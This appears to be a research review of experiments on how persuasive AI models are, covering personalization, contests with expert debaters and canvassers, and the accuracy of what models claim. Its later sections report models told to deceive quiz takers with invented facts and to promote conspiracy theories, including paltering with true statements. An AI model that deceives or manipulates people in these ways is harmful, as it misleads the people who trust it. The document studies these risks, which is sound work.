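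This is better evidence than a comparison of conversations that happened to contain more or fewer facts, because the researchers assigned the prompts at random. It still doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because a model told to present evidence probably also sounds more expert and organises its replies differently. The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, but with only eight prompts its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99.

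Personal data can help only if different people respond to different arguments. Suppose an argument about cost moves every listener 9 points and an argument about fairness moves every listener 6. A persuader should then use the cost argument on everyone, whatever their age or party. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude from their small effect that people differ only a little in which messages persuade them. This fits Hackenburg and Margetts's earlier *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), which found no clear benefit from tailoring political messages to the reader.

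Conversation increased persuasion more than personal data did. Talking with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than reading one of its 200-word messages, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. In conversation, a model can answer objections from a listener it knew nothing about beforehand. But it can also make more claims than fit in a short message, so the gain may not come from adapting to the listener.

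The three experiments had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether AI is more persuasive than people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI could surpass even elite persuaders because it can produce so much information almost instantly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers.

### The cost in accuracy

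To check the accuracy of what the models had told people, the researchers extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

Most of the claims (81%) were accurate, meaning they scored above 50. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate overall than the August 2024 version.

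Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive AI could be if someone combined the most persuasive model, prompt, training and use of personal data. In the 500 conversations that their analysis predicted would be most persuasive, the average effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. The models made an average of 22.5 claims in each of these 500 conversations, and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% overall. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one overall.

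The inaccurate claims may be a by-product of trying to produce so many facts, rather than the reason the models were persuasive. Conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Telling one large Llama model to make up information didn't make it significantly more persuasive either. However, that instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying works. The experiments show that persuasive models exposed people to more false information. They don't show how many people were deceived, because they measured opinions about policies rather than belief in the false claims.

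### Advertisements matched to personality

Advertising offers a more direct comparison of how well AI and people tailor messages. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) compared ads written by language models with ads written by human experts. In the first experiment, with 400 people, both kinds of ad targeted people high in one personality trait, either openness or neuroticism. Readers with the matching trait preferred the AI's version 51.1% of the time and the human version 48.9%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

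A second experiment, with 800 people, instead used ads based on general principles of persuasion, such as appeals to authority or to what most people choose. Participants preferred the AI's ads 59.1% of the time. People were less likely to choose an AI ad when they recognised it as one, but the AI ads still did better overall. Meguellati and colleagues attribute the advantage to more aspirational messages and a closer fit between words and pictures.

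The AI therefore only matched the experts when tailoring an ad to a personality, but beat them when writing one with general appeal. The two experiments are hard to compare directly, because the second added images and the first comes from an earlier paper, published in 2024. People's choices between two ads also don't show how much tailoring helped either ad, or whether anyone would buy the product. But the results don't support the idea that AI's advantage comes from fitting a message to each reader.

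### Reconciling the results

The 81.2% and the 0.43 points look contradictory partly because they come from different comparisons. Salvi and colleagues' 81.2% reflects both replacing a person with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with personal data to AI without it. The closest equivalent in the GPT-4 debates is the 49% rise in odds from adding data. That is still large, because it would raise a listener's 50% chance of finishing above a given rating to about 60%.

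However, the 49% comes from 150 debates with personal data and 150 without, so it may well be an overestimate. Hackenburg and colleagues analyzed tens of thousands of conversations, so their estimate of the average benefit is far more precise.

The format could also partly explain why tailoring mattered more in the debates. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences in each of three stages, so it had room for few arguments, and personal data could help it choose ones that suited the listener. A model that makes 25 claims in a conversation will probably include one that suits the listener even without personal data. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the length of replies while giving or withholding personal data.

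A lack of data doesn't explain the smaller effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found little benefit from tailoring even when they gave the models each participant's own reasons for their opinion, along with other personal data. Salvi and colleagues had expected tailoring to become more powerful with richer information than the six survey answers they used. Tailoring may add little because listeners reveal much of this information during the conversation. If someone opposes a new railway because of its cost and says so in the first message, a model without personal data can respond to that concern too. Participants in the GPT-4 debates argued an assigned side, so their messages revealed less about their own views.

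Information about how a listener is reacting might be more useful than a fixed profile. The heart-rate experiment by Wei and colleagues hints at this, but it was too small and changed too many things at once to be conclusive.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, argues that asking whether personalization can help is not very informative, because a persuader with personal data can do everything that one without it can, and more. This is true of a perfect persuader, who would ignore useless data, but a real one may use data badly, as the neutral Harborview assistant did with its analogies from people's jobs and hobbies. It is more useful to ask how much a particular use of data adds. In the largest test so far, it added less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

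The participants in these experiments were also paid, and most people wouldn't choose to spend nine minutes discussing a policy with a chatbot. Outside the lab, tailored messages have to compete for attention, as they did when AI accounts posted personalised comments on a Reddit forum.

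## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Early comparisons of AI with human persuaders found little difference on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven such studies, with 17,422 participants in total. The pooled Hedges' g, an effect size that works like d, was 0.02 in the AI's favor (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093), a difference that could easily be chance.

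But the individual results disagreed, and about three-quarters of the variation among them came from real differences between the studies. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the format (a single message or a conversation) or the domain (such as health or politics) explained the variation. None had a significant effect on its own. When they analyzed all three together, AI did better against people in conversations than in single messages, on health than on politics, and with GPT-4 than with Claude 3. But the researchers warn that this analysis may have found patterns in noise, because it estimated six numbers from only 12 results. GPT-3 models also came out as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

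The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the average is weak evidence about newer models. Most of the experiments also limited how much AI could write. Seven of the 12 results came from single messages, five of them under 200 words long. Two more came from the GPT-4 debates, where the model could write only a sentence or two at a time. If AI's advantage comes from how much it can write, these formats would have hidden it.

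### Stronger opponents and longer conversations

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave AI better opponents and far more space in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, also released as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four preregistered experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners.

In the first three experiments, listeners rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions. A person or an AI model then tried to persuade them by text chat. The conversations lasted up to ten turns and typically took 14 minutes. Afterward, listeners rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. Nobody told the listeners whether their partner was human. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were told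 to lead with information, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier study of 19 models.

The weakest human opponents were 132 ordinary online workers, who earned £12 an hour and a £10 bonus if they finished in the top tenth. A second group came from a three-week, four-round tournament of 1,154 people. The researchers invited back roughly the best tenth and offered them prizes of up to £1,000, plus a payment for each conversation based on how well they did relative to the AI.

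The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policy positions to argue, and the other human groups had to argue the same ones. The debaters also had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and some practice conversations. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour.

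| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

AI moved listeners about 12.9 points, and each of its leads is very unlikely to be due to chance. Skill clearly helped the human persuaders, but tournament winners with no professional training came within about a point of the debaters.

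A few people could have been better than the AI even if their group's average was lower, so the researchers estimated each persuader's effect in the first two experiments. The highest estimate for any person was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's average in those experiments. The researchers had adjusted each person's estimate toward the group average, because a score based on a couple of dozen conversations is noisy. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance alone.

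AI also led on all ten policy positions. Its lead was larger among listeners who initially disagreed with the position (8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of agreement) than among those who already leaned toward it (3.7 points at the 75th). The scale probably explains part of this difference, since someone who starts at 90 can move up only 10 points.

### Teaching the debaters how they lost

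For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. The tool also showed them their earlier conversations, how far each listener's opinion had shifted, and what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters then argued the same positions again for the same prizes.

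After coaching, the debaters' messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). They had also had more practice by then, so this small improvement may not have come from the tool. Compared with only the AI conversations in the same experiment, the AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. The 4.6 points in the table come from pooling the AI's conversations across three experiments.

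### Raising money for a charity

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus listeners chose to give to Save the Children after the conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve.

On average, people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI's effect was about 3.2 times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. The AI raised both the share of people who gave anything and the average gift among those who did.

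Giving away part of a small bonus is easier than setting up a monthly payment, so the result may not carry over to ordinary fundraising. The reason the AI won is also less clear here. Listeners rated it above the canvassers for making stronger arguments and teaching them more, but also for showing empathy and being more enjoyable to talk to. They rated it higher on every technique in the questionnaire, such as helping them plan to donate, perhaps because people who feel convinced rate everything about the speaker more highly. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. The explanation they tested for AI's success in changing opinions may therefore not apply to donations.

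### Limiting the AI to human length and speed

In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers added a version of the AI that wrote about as much as a debater, and about as fast, to find out how much length and speed mattered.

The speed was easy to control, because software could hold each reply back for about 92 seconds. Length was harder, since models follow word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

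target = (debaters' average − p × model's average so far) / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose the debaters average 51 words per message, the model has averaged 60 so far, and 40% of the conversations are done. The next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. If the model averages 45 words over the remaining 60%, its overall average will be 51. In practice, the limited AI ended up at 55.

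With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, leaving a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The limited AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unlimited one. Software assigned listeners to the two versions at random, so this is strong evidence that AI wins partly because of how much it can write and how quickly.

Listeners also rated the limited AI as more humanlike, by 7.5 points out of 100, but their ratings for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8. They felt less understood (6.8 points lower) and enjoyed the conversation less (6.4 points lower). Seeming more human evidently didn't make up for these losses. But the same change also shortened the AI's messages by four-fifths, so this doesn't show that a humanlike manner makes a speaker less persuasive.

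### Is it the number of claims?

The limits reduced the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and Hackenburg and colleagues think these claims explain most of AI's advantage. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders from the first two experiments, those that made more claims were more persuasive, and the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The analysis used a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The number of claims was also more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words was.

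The researchers then compared AI with people who made the same number of claims and found no detectable difference in persuasiveness. When they excluded the limited AI, AI was an estimated 0.9 points ahead, with an interval from 1.1 points behind to 3.0 ahead. When they included it, people were 1.4 points ahead, which could also be chance.

Yet the number of claims doesn't fully explain how persuasive each side was. The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of between four and five. The limited AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters' claims therefore seem to have been more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose better ones or because something else in their messages helped.

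This analysis, like the one in the study of 19 models, can't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. If they did, each claim might have added a little, or a longer list might just have looked like a stronger case. A longer list is also more likely to include a claim that suits the listener.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) helps separate the effect of facts from the effect of length. In the first experiment, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed in and rated their confidence in it. An AI then tried to talk them out of it. The researchers spread 1,290 people across eight versions of the experiment, removing one possible cause of the AI's success at a time.

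Roughly halving the length of the AI's replies didn't noticeably weaken its effect, and neither did telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. The only change that made the AI much less effective was telling it to persuade without facts or arguments, even though it could still be friendly or tell stories. In a second experiment, replacing the conversation with a single message written for the participant didn't noticeably reduce the effect.

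This supports the view that AI persuades mainly through what it says. That is less clear for policy opinions, which depend on values as well as evidence. The shorter replies were also still about half the usual length, a much milder limit than the one in the contest with debaters. The experiments had no human persuaders, although Costello and colleagues suggest people might do equally well if they could supply comparable evidence.

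### How much room this leaves for style

The contests with debaters and canvassers didn't compare AI with and without style adaptation. Every version of the AI could shift toward the listener's wording, and the researchers didn't measure whether it did. The limits on length and speed probably changed the AI's style too. A 55-word reply has less room than a 294-word one to acknowledge what the listener just said or to explain a point in familiar terms. Some of the 4.2 points that the AI lost could therefore be due to style.

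However, some evidence suggests that style did not matter much. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said afterward that they had relied more on stories, the listener's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. The persuaders chose their own approach, so those who relied less on facts may have been worse at using them. Still, if a personal manner were a strong advantage, these conversations should have been more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

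The researchers also counted words that convey certainty, because confident wording had partly explained an AI's success in an experiment with a deceptive quiz. In the new contests, AI used fewer words that strengthen a claim than the human persuaders did, and also fewer that soften one. Adjusting for these words didn't reduce AI's advantage. But word counts like these can't detect whether a speaker is adapting to a particular listener.

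*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports an older contest with experts that did vary the AI's voice at random. In it, 4,955 Americans read short political messages by GPT-4 or by professional political consultants. Some of GPT-4's messages used the language and beliefs of the reader's own party, some those of the other party, and some took on no role.

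Writing as a member of the reader's party gave GPT-4 no clear advantage over writing without a role. Its messages were about 1.2 points more persuasive with the role when arguing for a position and 1.3 points less persuasive when arguing against one, and both differences could be due to chance. Even without pretending to belong to the reader's group, GPT-4 wrote single messages that were more persuasive than the expert consultants', by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and 2.4 when arguing against one.

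The partisan voice may have been a poor imitation, since readers identified its party correctly only 46% of the time. It changed the arguments as well as the style. The partisan voice did seem to help on one issue, as messages claiming that US elections are rigged were 4.3 points more persuasive in the voice of the reader's party than in the other party's.

### When AI has the better delivery

Good delivery can help without any adaptation to the audience, as with the complaints that ChatGPT rewrote. The Oxford-style debates in *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) come close to showing the effect of better delivery when the arguments are about equally strong. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, took part in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns, and five people judged it without knowing who the debaters were.

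The judges generally scored the model higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality. On most measures of substance, including evidence and originality, the two sides scored equally. The model ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score, but it won 51.2% of the time, hardly any advantage despite its higher scores for presentation. These results are only weak evidence about persuasion, because the judges were deciding who had debated better. However, the judges' own opinions tended to move toward the side they had picked, whether human or model.

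AI's usual way of writing does change how people see an argument. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), British adults wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions, and an AI then wrote versions for them, which they could edit. Readers who didn't know which versions were AI-assisted rated those versions 23.4 points more informative, 9.5 points clearer and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales.

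The AI often started from only a numerical rating or a few bullet points, so it had to supply some of the substance itself. But readers' impressions still changed about half as much when it had the writer's whole paragraph and only had to rewrite it. The limited AI's lower ratings for argument strength and learning might therefore reflect plainer wording as well as fewer facts. Röttger and colleagues also report that AI writing was more persuasive when it distorted the writer's opinion and personality more.

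*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes an experiment that varied how detailed an AI's answers were and how confident they sounded. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed people's beliefs most. So a persuader who gets both detail and tone right should do better than one who only adds information.

### False claims that listeners missed

Each additional claim is also a chance to say something false. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used software to check the claims against the web and asked listeners whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The listeners' answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims the software found inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

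Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot, and about as closely associated with persuasion. A persuader who doesn't care about the truth could therefore pad an argument with invented facts, with little risk of the listener noticing during the chat.

This weakness isn't specific to conversations with AI. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The AI's instructions were to provide information, so its false claims were presumably mistakes. As in the study of 19 models, the researchers didn't test whether listeners came to believe those claims. AI does make more claims, though, and a model that makes 37 in a conversation can get more of them wrong than a debater who makes five.

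### How long the effect lasted

The researchers contacted the listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments gave new ratings.

| | Right after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

The AI still had a small but statistically significant effect, while the human persuaders' remaining effect was not statistically significant. AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations when people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

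At the follow-up, AI had kept about a seventh of its effect and the human persuaders about a twentieth. This counts against the worry that AI persuades people because its long, instant replies leave them too little time to think of objections. Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner, so if that were the reason, AI's effect would be expected to fade faster than the humans'. The human figure is too uncertain to show that AI's effect lasts longer, though, and the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

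A remaining effect of 1.9 points is small for any one person. It could matter in a close vote if a large share of voters had such conversations, but few people would have them without being paid. People who talk to the same chatbot every week might be affected more, because new conversations could renew the effect before it faded, but nobody has tested this yet.

### Strangers typing to each other

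All the listeners were paid volunteers from an online panel and had never met their persuaders. People already trust their doctor or an old friend in a way they don't trust a champion debater they have just met. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows. Experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might also do better than the persuaders in the study.

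The chat software also put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. They couldn't paste in prepared text, which kept them from using AI, and they couldn't type while waiting for the listener's reply. A campaign worker who texts with voters can do both, and with good prepared answers might close some of the gap in speed and number of claims.

Much of that gap would disappear in speech. A canvasser speaking at an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute can say nearly 240 words in the 95 seconds that a debater needed to type 54. An AI with a voice would have to talk at a similar pace to be understood, so it couldn't deliver 300 words in an instant. Tone of voice and rapport might then matter more, although the researchers cite two large studies that suggest otherwise. In one, political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. In the other, skilled non-judgmental listening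 didn't make video conversations more persuasive.

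## Steering people toward false answers: AI against paid human persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had people answer quiz questions while an AI or another person tried to talk them into an answer, which was often wrong. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could tell whether listeners came away believing something false. The contests with debaters and canvassers couldn't show this because they measured opinions about policy. The work first appeared as *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, with Philipp Schoenegger as first author.

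The main experiment took place in February 2025 with 1,242 people in the United States. Software randomly assigned 354 of them to be persuaders and the rest to be quiz takers. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Each quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some were trivia, such as whether Darwin's ship was called the Beagle. Others paired the real answer with an invented one, such as whether Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* or *The Ballet of the Swan*. The rest asked for forecasts, such as whether the stock market would be higher in two weeks.

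For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful. They had up to three minutes per question and weren't allowed to search the web.

Everyone earned £5 for about half an hour. The 50 most persuasive human persuaders, about one in seven, earned another £10. So did the 50 most accurate quiz takers among those with a persuader and the 25 most accurate among those working alone.

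Human and AI persuaders both made things up. One human persuader said that Darwin had sailed on the Terrier, a ship named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog. Claude told another quiz taker that the ship was HMS Endeavour and claimed to remember this from a history of science class.

### Counting the people who were misled

Compliance is the share of answers that matched what the persuader argued for, and accuracy is the share that were correct.

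| Persuader | Compliance, truthful | Compliance, deceptive | Accuracy, truthful | Accuracy, deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Quiz takers who worked alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Because they got the other 29.8% wrong, some people who complied with Claude's deceptive advice would have chosen the wrong answer anyway, and the 45.7% compliance rate overstates how often Claude misled people. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. When arguing for wrong answers, Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, from 70.2% to 55.1%, and human persuaders lowered it by 7.8 points.

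Claude was also better than human persuaders at steering quiz takers toward the right answer, but its lead in compliance was larger for deception (10.3 points) than for truth (3.5 points). Quiz takers already knew many of the answers, which left less room for truthful advice to help. That may not fully explain the difference, because when Liu and colleagues excluded 12 questions that more than 90% of people got right on their own, Claude's lead for truth shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant, while its lead for deception was still 9.7 points.

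The forecasting questions are a weaker test of deception because nobody knew the answers yet. Persuaders saw only the trend over the previous two weeks, so "deceptive" advice could turn out to be right. With these questions excluded, Claude lowered accuracy by about 19 points and human persuaders lowered it by about 9.

A follow-up experiment with 559 new participants tested another model, DeepSeek v3, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. People working alone got 75.3% right. Accuracy rose to 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for the right answer and fell to 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with those in the main experiment, using only the types of question that both experiments shared:

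| Persuader | Compliance, truthful | Compliance, deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 91.9% | 34.7% |
| Human | 89.8% | 28.2% |

DeepSeek's lead over people was statistically significant only for deception. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the participants came from separate samples.

Unsure quiz takers might follow advice without believing the answer they pick is right. Quiz takers reported more confidence in their answers with Claude (78.9% on average) than with a human persuader (75.3%) or alone (66.5%). But these averages combine truthful and deceptive advice, so they don't show how sure the misled people were.

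The human persuaders were ordinary online workers, who typed an average of 14 words per question compared with Claude's 70. The results therefore show that these models deceived people better than hurried amateurs did, but an experienced con artist might have done better.

### Did confident wording do the work?

To find out why Claude did better, Liu and colleagues counted hedges such as "maybe", boosters such as "very", and maximizers such as "absolutely" and "completely". Claude used fewer hedges and boosters than people did but more maximizers, and only the maximizers helped to explain its lead.

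The analysis multiplies two estimates. Claude used about 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than people did, and each additional maximizer per 100 words went with 10.4 points more compliance:

lead through maximizers = 0.15 × 10.4 ≈ 1.5 points

That is about a fifth of Claude's overall lead of 7.6 points. Even this fifth is uncertain, because nobody assigned the wording at random. A persuader may say "absolutely" when it has a good story, and the story, not the word, may persuade the listener. The count was also crude, because the list had only eight maximizers and left out "definitely", which Claude used repeatedly in the published sample chats.

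Message length may have mattered more. Analyzed alone, word count accounted for an estimated 6.5 points of Claude's lead. The estimate fell to 4.8 points (interval −1.4 to 10.9) when the analysis included the other features, so length could explain most of the lead or none of it. DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude but was less persuasive, which also suggests that confident wording wasn't enough.

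Such words didn't explain AI's lead over debaters and canvassers in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. People tend to believe confident speakers, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. They may have relied on it more in short chats about obscure facts, which gave them little to judge except how sure the adviser sounded, than in 14-minute conversations about policy, which left more room for evidence. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

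Work that deliberately changed wording gives better evidence that it matters. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to exactly the statements that were wrong. Acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones changed little (79% to 74%, not statistically significant). *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a way to isolate tone further, by randomly giving explanations hedged, neutral or confident wording whether or not they contain an error. It also cites earlier findings that a confident tone raises trust even in wrong answers.

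Confident wording can mislead people even when nobody intends to deceive them. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of the wrong answers in a test of language models contained no hedge, such as "maybe". The models hedged more often when they were wrong than when they were right, but 40.2% of their unhedged answers were still wrong.

### Confident with everyone, or confident to suit the listener?

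Counting maximizers (words like "definitely") can't show whether a persuader is adapting to each listener. A persuader who says "definitely" to everyone has a confident style but isn't adapting it. One who adapts might say "definitely *The Scream*" to someone who wants a quick answer and "I'm fairly sure it's *The Scream*" to someone who distrusts bold claims.

Liu and colleagues instructed Claude to write casually, make occasional typos and adapt its style to its partner's tone. They gave it these instructions in every conversation, and the human persuaders could adapt too. The experiment therefore can't show whether adaptation contributed to Claude's lead, or how much.

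The models could deceive people about facts, but their casual style didn't hide that they were AIs. When asked at the end, 91% of Claude's partners and 92% of DeepSeek's said they had been talking to an AI. About half of the quiz takers with a human persuader wrongly thought their partner was an AI, and they complied about as much as those who thought it was a person.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank over the ten questions, even though it kept the whole conversation in memory and so had more to work with at each question if it was adapting to the listener. It started about 13 points above them and lost about one point per question, leaving it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. DeepSeek started about 7 points above them and lost 0.8 points per question. The human persuaders' success held steady.

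The models became less persuasive as the quiz went on, mainly when they argued for wrong answers. Claude's compliance rate for wrong answers fell by 1.6 points per question, while the decline for right answers could have been chance. Quiz takers had apparently learned to distrust Claude. After a question on which they stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference (60.0% and 59.1%).

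People who know more answers have this experience more often and are harder to persuade anyway, which could explain some of the fall. That doesn't explain why human persuaders had no similar fall. The models may also have become easier to recognise as persuaders because they repeated themselves. A newer Claude model counted an average of 5.3 repeated sentence patterns or rhetorical habits per conversation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.7 for DeepSeek, compared with 3.1 for people.

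The decline in the models' persuasiveness is weak evidence against adaptation being a powerful advantage. Such an advantage might have made the models more persuasive as they learned about their partners, but being caught giving a wrong answer could have hurt them more than adapting helped. The heart-rate experiment by Wei and colleagues switched adaptation on and off, but it measured opinions on questions with no correct answer, so it doesn't show whether adaptation helps a model deceive.

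### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

People may take conspiracy theories more seriously than quiz questions such as who painted *The Scream*. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed the theory with an AI randomly assigned to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed about 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

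The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, and the fourth used four newer models. The instructions allowed the models to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |
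| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | −17.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | −25.3 points |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | −18.5 points |

On average, the models that followed their instructions were about as good at creating false beliefs as at correcting them, unless they had to be accurate. However, very large changes in belief were more often toward the truth. With the unguarded GPT-4o, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor.

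The models had to argue in the same style, as a confident expert, whichever side they took, so the experiments can't show whether confidence helped. Nor can they show whether AI is better than people at spreading conspiracy theories, because they included no human persuaders.

Still, the third experiment suggests that a confident manner can't fully explain GPT-4o's persuasiveness. Its instructions were the same as in the second experiment, except that they required truthful arguments instead of allowing invented ones. The share of clearly false claims in arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the increase in belief fell by more than half. Belief rose less partly because GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, and often argued against it instead. But even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as in the second experiment.

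Participants in the third experiment were recruited separately from those in the second and were about 11 years younger on average. The age difference probably doesn't explain the weaker effect, since arguments against the theories worked about as well in both groups.

A model can use true statements to create a false impression, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. For example, it could mention the CIA's real LSD experiments to make an unrelated plot sound likely. Checking each claim separately wouldn't expose this. Even in the quarter of conversations where standard GPT-4o was most accurate, its arguments for a theory raised belief by 11.5 points.

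### Deception on request, with little at stake

In both sets of experiments, the researchers told the models to mislead people. In the quiz, Claude's instructions described a role-playing game with a consenting partner, in which lying was "part of the fun". The results show what the models can do when told to deceive, but not how often they would deceive without being told to.

Models also differ in their willingness to promote falsehoods. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it argued against them in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief in the theories fell by an average of 14.0 points. The other three newer models usually complied, and between 41% and 89% of their claims in support of the theories were false.

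The people being misled also had little at stake, since a wrong answer in the quiz could lose them at most a chance of winning £10. With more to lose, people might resist harder, and outside the experiment they could look up the answer. The conspiracy experiments included only people who began between 25 and 75 on the belief scale, who may be easier to persuade than people with firm views.

The false beliefs were also easy to correct, at least straight away. After the unguarded GPT-4o argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had probably misled them, and an AI rebutted its false claims in a second conversation. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Someone misled outside an experiment may never receive such a correction.

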